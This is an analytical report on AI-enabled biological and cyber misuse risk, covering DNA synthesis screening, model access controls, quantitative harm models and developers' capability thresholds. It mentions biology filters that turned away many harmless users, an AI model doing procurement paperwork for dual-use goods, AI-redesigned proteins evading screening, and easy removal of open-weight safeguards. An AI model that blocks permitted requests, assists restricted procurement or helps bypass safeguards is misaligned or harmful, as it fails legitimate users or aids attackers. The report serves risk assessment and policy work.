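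The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, which is its largest gap. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the policy affects that person only if suppliers choose to screen everyone. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers and has identified bills in both chambers that a law could be based on.

王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*, relays several American specialists' views on new US rules for synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening, but questioned whether NIST would have enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT expects the policy to make misuse harder, though he finds some of its key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy doesn't apply outside the United States or cover synthesisers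 already in use, and that scientists can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

Screening coverage matters because a buyer needs only one supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 targets of the funder Sentinel Bio, which wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and each of those caught 90% of dangerous orders, a buyer who picked one supplier at random would get a dangerous order through 28% of the time. A buyer who knew which suppliers didn't screen would always get through. Sentinel Bio therefore also wants to keep potential attackers from knowing which suppliers are weak.

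Other countries could narrow the gap with similar rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market, even without an international agreement.

AI can weaken screening because software that looks for resemblance to known threats becomes less reliable if AI can redesign a sequence while preserving its function. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could evade screening software in computer-based tests. They did not show that the designs would be dangerous, and the software's makers released fixes before the study appeared. Hindustan Times concludes that someone must fund regular updates and check that suppliers use them. A one-time certificate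 would gradually lose value as design tools improved.

The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for mandatory screening of nucleic acid synthesis in a June 2026 open letter (described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). US Senator Ossoff (2026) quotes a letter from the same companies' executives warning that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons may "meaningfully erode". If they do, society would have to rely more on physical barriers. The executives also have an interest in mandatory screening, because other companies would bear most of its cost.

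### Controlled access to models

Developers can also restrict which users receive a model's most sensitive help. When someone asks Claude Fable 5 a biology question that its filters consider risky, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results should now encounter far fewer switches. The size of the reduction suggests that the earlier filters had affected many harmless users, but the figure doesn't measure whether more harmful requests now get through.

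A filter screens the text of a request, which often doesn't show why someone is asking. Anthropic concludes that developers should reserve the most capable biological help for users whose identity and institution they have verified. RAND also favours managed access and cites existing systems for sharing human genome data as a precedent.

Verifying users would work better against impostors than against a state programme with real scientists. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom, as Anthropic notes, believed they were doing basic or defensive work. Such a scientist could honestly pass a check of credentials and purpose, so developers would still need to monitor how verified users behaved.

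How well restrictions work also depends on what else is available. After Anthropic banned accounts connected with the mosquito-borne virus research, the operator who had supplied access returned within days. A study by Guerra's team found that some open-weight models were about as capable as leading closed ones, and that removing their safeguards was easy and cheap. Once a sufficiently capable open-weight model exists, restricting access to closed models adds little protection against anyone who can run it.

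### Detection and response

An attacker who obtains advice and materials may still have to avoid detection for months. Screening companies, AI developers and customs officers can notice warning signs, but each sees only part of a project. US border officers, for example, can seize suspicious biological material but lack standard procedures for identifying it, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*. AI may make their job harder, because dangerous laboratory-made material could look like an ordinary research sample.

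AI can also help people obtain restricted goods. In another case from Anthropic, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find intermediaries and draft purchase documents for goods with both civilian and military uses. The model did much of the office work involved in trying to buy the goods, though it didn't supply them. Each request looked routine by itself, so a developer may need to connect many conversations to detect a project like this. It may also need to share what it finds with the authorities responsible for trade controls.

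The last part of RAND's strategy is to respond quickly to an attack and establish who carried it out, so that potential attackers expect to gain little and to be punished. Guerra thinks this could deter states that model safeguards wouldn't stop. But establishing responsibility can be difficult. When anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant. A state that expects a similar delay may feel safer attacking. The threat of punishment also may not deter a person who is prepared to die or wants credit for the attack.

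Medical preparation is useful whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more investment in vaccines and hospital preparedness. These measures reduce the damage an attack can do and protect people against natural outbreaks, but they don't make an attack harder to carry out.

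## From uplift to expected harm

An uplift trial measures only one part of expected harm. Researchers have published models that estimate the total, in deaths or dollars, for epidemics, computer worms and other cyberattacks. These estimates depend heavily on judgement, and working through the models can show which assumptions matter most.

### A model of lone attackers and epidemics

Righetti models one harmful outcome, in which an individual or a group of up to five people deliberately causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. His model multiplies six factors.

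| Factor | What it measures | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | People who could afford the equipment | Degree statistics and wealth surveys |
| Laboratory success | The share who could make a known virus in a working laboratory | Expert surveys and error rates in other technical work |
| Operational success | The share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles and avoid arrest | Past plots and crimes, and an expert survey |
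| Willingness | The share of capable people who would try in a given year | Rates of other rare kinds of violence |
| Escalation | The chance that a release kills more than 10,000 people | Mostly private conversations with experts |
| Damage | Deaths if an epidemic takes off | Records of natural epidemics |

He estimates the first four separately for three groups: about 150,000 laboratory biologists with doctorates, 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others.

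The evidence is much better for some factors than for others. Degree statistics and records of natural epidemics are plentiful, but nobody has data on how often lone attackers overcome the practical obstacles to releasing a virus. Righetti therefore looked at loosely similar cases. Of 48 recorded attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon, 10 succeeded (21%). Of 23 sophisticated heists, 18 succeeded (78%). Of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War, two injured the target (6%). He treats the heists as an upper limit and the assassination plots as a lower one, which leaves a wide range.

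For escalation, he multiplies a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it and an 80% chance that it spreads, which gives 16%. His final estimate is about 20%. He doesn't publish the detailed reasoning because it is too sensitive.

### How a ten-point rise becomes a sevenfold one

Righetti's main scenario assumes that AI passes two tests and that nobody adds new safeguards in response. In a randomised trial, AI raises by ten percentage points the share of STEM graduates who can make a virus within three months. In a second trial, it helps them write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9 on average, twice the 3.5 that teams with only the internet scored in RAND's early planning study.

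He then changes several of the model's inputs.

| Group | Laboratory success, without and with AI | Operational success | Willingness per million a year, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 20%, 40% | 67% | 0.3, 0.3 |
| STEM graduates | 1%, 11% | 26% | 0.03, 0.06 |
| Others | 0.1%, 1% | 26% | 0.01, 0.02 |

The annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, or from about once in 670 years to once in 95. Multiplying the inputs by hand gives nearly the same totals and shows where the rise comes from. For STEM graduates without AI, the calculation is 20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million × 0.2, which is about 0.03% a year.

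| Group | Without AI | With AI | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 0.12% | 0.24% | 12% |
| STEM graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% | 67% |
| Others | 0.01% | 0.21% | 20% |
| All | 0.16% | 1.14% | |

STEM graduates account for two-thirds of the rise. The biologists make up less than 0.1% of the people in the model, but they account for about three-quarters of the risk without AI and about a fifth with it. The model therefore predicts that AI changes who the most likely attacker is, much like the crossover from strong to weak actors that Sandberg and Nelson describe.

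The ten-point rise in the trial explains less of this than it seems to. The next table makes Righetti's changes one at a time.

| Change | Annual probability after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 0.16% |
| STEM graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success rises from 20% to 40% | 0.59% |
| Others' laboratory success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 0.69% |
| Willingness doubles among STEM graduates and others | 1.14% |

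The trial would measure only the rise in STEM graduates' success, which by itself makes an epidemic about three times as likely. The other changes are Righetti's judgements about what else would happen if AI were this capable. They are plausible, since a system that can teach a graduate to make a virus would probably help a biologist too. But a developer who presented the sevenfold increase as the consequence of a trial result would leave out most of the assumptions behind it.

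Doubling willingness accounts for nearly half of the rise when it is the last change made. If it came first, before anyone's ability had improved, it would add only 0.04 percentage points, because the factors multiply and extra willingness matters much more when more of the willing can succeed. Righetti's simulations show the same pattern. Raising STEM graduates' laboratory success to 10% alone leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one per million alone leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000 a year.

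The model has no separate increase for better attack plans, even though the scenario includes them. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who can make a virus today are unusually capable, so they would also be unusually good at the practical side. AI would bring in less capable people, and he assumes that its help with planning would roughly offset their lower ability. If planning help instead raised operational success among STEM graduates and others from 26% to 50%, the annual probability with AI would be about 2%. If the newcomers' lower ability reduced the success rate to 13%, the annual probability would be about 0.7%. No published trial shows which of these success rates is closer to the truth.

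The evidence on whether AI has reached the laboratory threshold is also unsettled. Even the largest laboratory trial, Active Site's, couldn't rule out a rise as big as the one in Righetti's scenario, because the upper end of its confidence interval corresponds to a rise of slightly more than ten points.

### A mislabelled row and some awkward medians

The third factor in Righetti's summary tables makes these results hard to reproduce. The tables label it as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped" and give 67% for biologists. Read literally, this means that only a third of biologists would get through.

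The numbers fit the opposite reading. In Righetti's detailed estimates, about 33,000 biologists could succeed in the laboratory, and two-thirds of them (22,000) would also succeed operationally. The totals also fit this reading.

| Reading of the row | Capable actors without AI | Capable actors with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share who get through | 124,000 | 1.1 million |
| Share who fail | 306,000 | 3.1 million |
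| Righetti's simulated totals | 89,000 | 981,000 |

The label is almost certainly a mistake, and it reverses his judgement that biologists would handle practical obstacles better than novices. The figure for STEM graduates also varies within his report, from 26% in the detailed tables to 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. Using 33% for them and the others would raise the annual probability with AI from 1.1% to about 1.4%.

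Even with the right label, multiplying by hand doesn't exactly match Righetti's totals, because he gets them by simulation. The simulation draws a random value for each factor from the range he considers plausible, multiplies the values, repeats this 100,000 times and reports the median result. The median of a product can differ from the product of the medians. Suppose two factors are each equally likely to be 1, 2 or 9. Both medians are 2, so multiplying them gives 4, but the median of the nine possible products is 9.

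The gap is larger for deaths. A 0.15% chance of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people would mean 3,750 expected deaths a year, but Righetti reports 2,000. With AI, the same calculation gives about 26,000, and he reports 14,000. Part of the reason is that 2.5 million is close to the mean of his damage range of 100,000 to 10 million deaths, while the median of such a lopsided range is nearer one million.

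Expected harm is an average, so unlikely but enormous losses raise it much more than they raise the median. Righetti's 90% range for annual deaths without AI runs from 146 to 35,000. If that uncertainty is lognormal, the skewed shape he uses for many of his inputs, the mean is about four times the median. Expected deaths would then be roughly 8,000 a year without AI and 58,000 with it. These means are even less certain than the medians because they depend on the extreme end of the range, but reporting only the medians makes the risk look smaller than the model implies.

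Righetti converts the increase of 12,000 deaths a year into about $100 billion, using the US government's value of roughly $8.75 million per life. The total leaves out illness and lost economic output.

He also considers a scenario in which AI helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000. A developer that tracked only the chance of an attack would miss most of that change.

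### What reviewers and forecasters thought

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Each read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and gave their own ranges for every factor. They then saw the result their ranges implied and could give a different final answer if it seemed wrong.

| Estimate, without and with AI | Righetti | Median of the six experts | Median of all reviewers |
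|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of an epidemic | 0.15%, 1.05% | 0.2%, 0.6% | 0.1%, 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000, 14,000 | 5,000, 7,000 | 2,000, 8,000 |

The reviewers agreed with Righetti about the rough size of the risk but expected AI to add less to it. They thought AI would increase the number of capable people from 75,000 to 350,000, a much smaller rise than Righetti's, which ends at 981,000. One noted that equipment and materials would still cost money. Others saw no good basis for assuming that AI would make people more willing to attack, which accounts for nearly half of Righetti's increase.

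The medians agree, but individual reviewers disagreed widely. For some factors, one reviewer's entire 90% range lay above another's. They also disagreed about whether technical training makes people more or less likely to become violent extremists. All of them had read Righetti's estimates before giving their own, so their answers may have moved closer to his.

A survey by the Forecasting Research Institute avoids that problem because its 46 experts and 22 superforecasters answered related questions without seeing Righetti's estimates. Righetti used their answers as one of his sources.

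| Factor | Righetti's estimate | Survey, as Righetti summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory success, biologists with doctorates | 20% | About 11% |
| Laboratory success, STEM graduates | 1% | About 1% |
| Operational success, STEM graduates | 26% | 1% to 10% |
| Willingness per million a year, biologists | 0.3 | 1 to 100 |
| Willingness per million a year, STEM graduates | 0.03 | 0.01 to 100 |

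The survey supports Righetti's laboratory estimates fairly well. The operational figures are hard to compare because the survey's questions were about STEM graduates in general, while Righetti wanted the rate among those already able to make a virus.

The two differ most on willingness. Righetti suspects that some respondents misread the question, and he treats their answers as an upper limit. The high end looks impossible, because if 100 in every million capable biologists attacked each year, his model would predict an epidemic about every two and a half years from that group alone. But the low end, one per million, is harder to dismiss. At that rate, biologists would add about 0.4% to the yearly risk of an epidemic even without AI, more than twice his total for all three groups.

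The survey also asked whether a virus capable of causing an epidemic is already known. The answers fell into two clusters, so an average would represent almost nobody's opinion. Some respondents had also misunderstood the question, and Righetti gave the result little weight.

### Worms and the missing exploit

More is known about willingness in cyber security, because many people have already released worms, malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. Halstead and Righetti (2026) note in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that individual hackers regularly launched worms between 1998 and 2005, infecting from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made such attacks much harder, and states have carried out the recent major ones.

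The report focuses on worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. The two best-known examples, WannaCry and NotPetya, date from 2017. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Worst-case versions might have cost around $100 billion, but WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's creators had designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine.

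Halstead and Righetti identify one bottleneck, developing what they call elite exploits. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. An elite exploit works against widely used software, gives the attacker extensive control and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed that developing one is much harder than the other tasks in making a worm, in many cases by a factor of ten or more.

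There is some historical evidence that attacks can soon follow when an important obstacle disappears. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked advanced exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and within two months both WannaCry and NotPetya had used them. Biology lacks this sort of evidence. Still, two attacks are a small sample, and they don't show that a lone hacker with the same exploits could have done the rest of the work.

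The main scenario again starts from an imagined study. It finds that leading AI models enable 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time effort. The models are open-weight and have no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti then estimated the damage by combining capability, willingness and losses per attack, and also asked their respondents to estimate the total.

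| Estimate | Method | Effect of the AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Annual damage from the first major worm | Risk model | Up by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion |
| Chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 | Direct question | Roughly tripled |
| Total damage from all worms in 2026 | Direct question | Up two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars |

The dollar figures differ partly because the model stops counting after the first major worm, while the direct question covers every worm that year. If one leaked technique led to several attacks, the model would leave out the later ones.

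Even so, the added damage in the worm model is well below the $100 billion a year that Righetti estimates for epidemics, because each worm does far less harm than an epidemic, although worms are much more likely. The comparison also depends on the value placed on a human life and on what the worm model includes. It counts only economic losses, so it would leave out deaths if, for example, a worm shut down hospitals.

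Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents. They broadly agreed on the total but disagreed sharply about how willing states are to release worms and how capable mid-tier attackers are. Different combinations of these inputs can produce the same total, so the agreement doesn't show which safeguards would work. If states are the main danger, for instance, restricting amateurs' access to models will achieve little.

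The survey also asked about two safeguards. One was to keep models closed, with refusals and protections against users who try to get around them. The other was to give trusted defenders access four months before an open release. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected both safeguards to reduce the risk. Respondents thought refusals would mainly stop less skilled attackers, and several doubted that four months would be enough for defenders.

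In the survey, which ended in January 2026, the median expert expected AI to reach the 25% threshold in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Leading models were then good at finding software flaws but weak at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was later far better than earlier models at developing exploits, and Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative. They don't think AI has reached the threshold, because when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model of the same ability would reach it.

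The damage estimates describe what would happen *if* AI reached the threshold, so the forecasters' mistake about timing doesn't invalidate them, but it does make them more urgent. It may also change them, because defenders can use similar models to find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them. An estimate for 2026 would be too high for a later year if defenders had repaired many of the flaws by then, and too low if attackers had moved faster.

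### From benchmark scores to losses

Both GovAI models start from the result of an imagined study. Developers more often have benchmark scores, which the research organisation SaferAI has tried to connect to losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind SaferAI's nine cyber risk models. In seven of them, estimated risk was higher with AI than without it.

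The method begins with scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a way of attacking. For each scenario, the assessor estimates how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success causes. The baseline is the risk from attackers who use little or no AI.

These quantities allow for several kinds of uplift. AI can make attacks more effective, increase their volume or help attackers reach more valuable targets.

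| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 10 | 20 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.5 million |
| Expected damage each year | $50 million | $288 million |

No single factor more than doubles, but expected damage rises almost sixfold. A test that measured only the chance of success would show a 1.6-fold increase and miss the rest. Separating the factors also helps a defender choose a response. Limits on how much each customer can use a model would reduce the number of attempts, while better backups would reduce the damage.

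To include a new AI model, the assessor needs experts' estimates of how a model's benchmark score would change each quantity. The experts might judge that an attacker has a 30% chance of completing a step without AI, 40% with a model that solves half of a set of benchmark tasks, and 55% with one that solves nearly all of them. When a developer releases a model that solves three-quarters of the tasks, the assessor can estimate the attacker's chance from these answers without assembling the experts again.

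This makes the method quick to update, but the benchmark is only as useful as the experts' judgement about what its scores mean. Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection still applies, since a score doesn't show whether criminals will adopt a tool or how much it will help them earn. The method also stops distinguishing between models once they all score close to 100%, which may be when the differences between them matter most.

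Experts first make individual estimates, then discuss and revise them. They give a most likely value and a range for each quantity, so that the simulation can include their uncertainty. Few people know both AI and cybercrime well, so Murray and colleagues also use language models as estimators, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. This saves time, but a model may have learned the same errors as the experts, in which case agreement between them would be weak evidence that the estimates are correct.

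The result is meant to be a specific claim, such as 90% confidence that a model with a given score would cause more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. Murray and colleagues compare this with aviation, where American regulators require that failures that would prevent safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI risk assessors have far less evidence than aviation engineers, who can test parts and study decades of flight records.

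### False precision and thin data

A figure such as 1.05% looks like a measurement, and people may remember it but forget the uncertainty. Righetti's 90% range for it runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. His reviewers' uncertainty grew at each stage, from about a factor of ten for the number of capable actors to a factor of 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths.

Experts can also use similar models and reach opposite conclusions. Righetti's example is the scholars Bunn and Mueller, who did so when estimating the risk of nuclear terrorism. A model makes such a disagreement easier to locate, but it doesn't show who is right.

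Some of the uncertainty matters less when an assessor takes the ratio of the risk with AI to the risk without it. If the true chance of escalation were 10% instead of 20%, both of Righetti's risk estimates would halve, and AI would still make an epidemic seven times as likely. The ratio depends on the changes he attributes to AI, not on escalation or damage. But marginal risk is the difference between the two estimates, so it would halve too. He puts that difference at about one percentage point a year, with a range from 0.1 to 10.

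Such a wide range can still be enough for a decision. Righetti values the annual harm in his main scenario at about $100 billion, with a range from $10 billion to $1 trillion. A safeguard that prevented half of that harm for $1 billion a year would be worthwhile even at the low end, where it would prevent $5 billion of harm. An equally effective safeguard that cost $20 billion a year would be worthwhile at the central estimate but not at the low end, so the developer would need better evidence or have to decide how much caution to apply.

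The more serious objection is that there is little data. No lone attacker has ever caused an epidemic, so Righetti infers willingness from other events. He gets about 0.01 willing STEM graduates per million a year from cases of people who pursued biological agents and might have switched to an epidemic one, and about 0.1 from attempts to assassinate American presidents. His estimate of 0.03 lies between these figures, but neither comparison is close enough to show that it is right. Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in willingness across all groups would produce a tenfold error in the result.

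The absence of attacks so far is also weak evidence of how likely they are. Thirty years without an epidemic would be about 96% likely if the annual chance of one were 0.15%, and still about 64% likely if that chance were ten times higher.

More uplift trials would narrow the estimate of laboratory success but leave actors' willingness to cause harm as uncertain as before. Identifying that gap is useful even if no one trusts the final estimate of expected harm.

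Cyber models are easier to check against real outcomes because attacks happen constantly. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses barely change, researchers can find out why. The mismatch would be informative but not conclusive. Losses might stay flat because the model was wrong or because defenders acted on the warning.

### Building a total from parts

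An assessor can estimate each factor separately instead of asking experts directly how likely an epidemic is. This helps when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Hardly anyone has a well-founded opinion on the annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic, but plenty of people can estimate how many biologists there are or how often trained staff make mistakes.

Errors may also partly cancel. Suppose each of six factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, the product will usually be within a factor of about 15 of the truth. If all six are too high or all six are too low, it could be wrong by a factor of 729.

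One reason they might lean the same way is a mistake called the multiple-stage fallacy. People estimating a long series of steps tend to overlook the links between them, and may be reluctant to give any single step a very high probability. If each of six estimates is 30% too low, the product is about an eighth of what it should be. Righetti warned his reviewers about this and raised his own estimate of operational success to allow for it. One reviewer still found laboratory and operational success too closely linked to separate. Another worried that the process compounds errors and said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

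Experts' direct estimates can account for routes and connections that a model leaves out, but they don't show what the experts assumed. If two experts estimate 0.1% and 1%, neither can tell whether they disagree about biology, policing or human nature. A direct estimate may also reflect how easily the expert can imagine the event, especially if it has never happened.

Righetti and his co-author used both methods in the worm report and found broadly similar totals. This is mildly reassuring, but the estimates weren't independent, because the people estimating the total had often just worked through the parts or read the researchers' analysis. A fairer test would be to randomly assign forecasters to estimate either the parts or the total for events whose outcome will be known within a year or two, such as losses from a particular type of cyberattack. Even a clear result might not apply to epidemics,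 where the parts are harder to estimate and there may never be an outcome to check.

Until someone runs such a test, asking experts for both the factors and a direct estimate is useful because a large gap between them reveals a problem. If an expert's factors imply an epidemic every 2,000 years but their direct estimate is one every 100, the model may have left out an important route, or the expert may be reacting to a vivid scenario. The expert can then review the factors to find out which.

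## Thresholds in company policies and law

Most AI developers rely on capability thresholds, which require stronger safeguards once a model can do something dangerous. Developers rarely base release decisions on an estimate of the expected harm. A *risk threshold* limits the probability or amount of harm. California and New York define a catastrophe by the deaths and damage it causes, which brings these laws closer to a risk threshold.

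A capability threshold usually specifies who gets help, what they could do with it, and how much difference the model makes. Checking whether a model meets the threshold also requires a baseline, which many thresholds leave out.

### What the thresholds claim

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical one could open unprecedented routes. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table breaks down the wording that Anterola and colleagues quote from the policies of OpenAI (April 2025), Google DeepMind (September 2025) and Anthropic (April 2026).

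| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Novices | Create known threats | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle | Not stated | Enough to make it possible |
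| OpenAI High, cyber | Not stated | Expand attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | Existing bottlenecks | Removes them |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Nobody, or someone who only sets a goal | Exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or carry out new kinds of attack | Not stated | Full automation |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | Obtain and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
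| Anthropic CB-2 | Actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Cause damage far beyond catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Google DeepMind, biological and similar weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | Unspecified uplift |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" through high-impact attacks | Work without generative AI | "Sufficient" |

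OpenAI compares its models with a fixed 2021 baseline for biology and chemistry, so small gains from successive models add up. Amazon instead compares its models with other publicly available research and tools, which improve every year. Jackson, Raman and colleagues warn in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that comparing new models with earlier AI can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal.

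Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it doesn't define how much harm is "severe". OpenAI's Critical level for cyber mainly concerns what the model can do by itself, though someone would still have to supply access and computing power.

Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy described dangerous cyber capabilities but put off setting a threshold, and the February 2026 version dropped the category. That April, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cyber and introduced safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 in AISI's simulated network attack, and Anthropic restricted access to it even though no threshold required it to. Outsiders couldn't have predicted the restriction from the policy or held Anthropic to it.

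### Decisions in 2026

In less than a month, OpenAI went from suspecting that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyber to concluding that it had. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that level. OpenAI tightened its controls, paused internal work with Astra that did not meet them, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary.

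That day, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20% and reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This meets the first half of the definition, so OpenAI didn't also have to show that Astra could devise new kinds of attack. The decision doesn't include an estimate of how many attacks would follow.

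Critical is OpenAI's highest level, so a more dangerous successor to GPT-6.1 Astra would get the same rating. Later decisions depend more on whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explains that the company held back Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before outside release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable.

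In biology, Anthropic has treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The decision was a precaution rather than a confident finding. In April 2026, Anthropic kept the classification for Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and judged that neither had reached CB-2. The later Claude Opus 5.5 has the same status.

Anthropic has doubts about both definitions. In its report on Opus 4.7, which Anterola and colleagues quote, the company found it hard to be confident whether a model passes CB-1. It also acknowledged that, on a literal reading of CB-2, "many models already" give significant help. Anthropic rejected that reading because it didn't match the risks the policy was meant to address, and expected to revise the wording.

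Its conclusion that Opus 4.7 had not reached CB-2 is therefore a judgement about what the threshold is for. The conclusion may well be correct, because significant help with written work might not remove the bottleneck in laboratory work. But a developer that interprets its own threshold after testing a model has a conflict of interest.

OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it met the definition. In November 2025, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons. These results don't show which model was more dangerous, because the companies use different tests. OpenAI asks whether a model could help novices create a known threat, while Google DeepMind asks whether it would increase expected severe harm.

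### Deaths, dollars and risk tiers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk by its outcome. Anterola and colleagues summarise the threshold in both laws as an AI model materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This threshold covers much smaller events than CB-2 does. An attack that killed 60 people would meet the casualty test, even though it would be far less severe than COVID-19.

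SB 53 counts damage from a single incident. If criminals used AI to steal $20,000 from each of 100,000 people in separate attacks, the total would be $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the law's threshold. An annual estimate of expected harm would include all of these thefts.

It is still unclear how much help counts as a "material" contribution. If an AI system saves an attacker two weeks on a plan that later kills 60 people, the number of deaths is known, but people could disagree about whether saving two weeks was material.

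SB 53 also requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer faces fines of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer with vague thresholds may therefore face less legal risk than one with precise ones.

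The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. A developer can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code relies on risk tiers that each developer defines, not on a single figure for deaths or damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also gives no number when it describes systemic cyber risk as significantly lowering barriers for attackers or significantly increasing the impact they could have.

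### "Material uplift" without a number

Jackson and colleagues criticise developers for using words such as "material", "meaningful" and "significant" without defining them. If AI raised novices' chance of success from 1% to 3%, the increase would be material under a rule that required a doubling, but not under one that required a gain of ten percentage points.

Amazon's cyber threshold refers to "material uplift" without giving a number, so the researchers who ran its attack-planning trial had to choose one. They chose 10% of the scoring scale, and having a specific number made the trial's result easier to check.

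Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure written commitments, not how carefully companies behave. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which develops quantitative risk models, so they may value explicit limits more than other assessors would.

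A few companies do use numbers. Jackson and colleagues list several:

- The AI developer Magic sets one part of its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs.
- Meta refers to software flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month to find.
- xAI defines catastrophic misuse as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.
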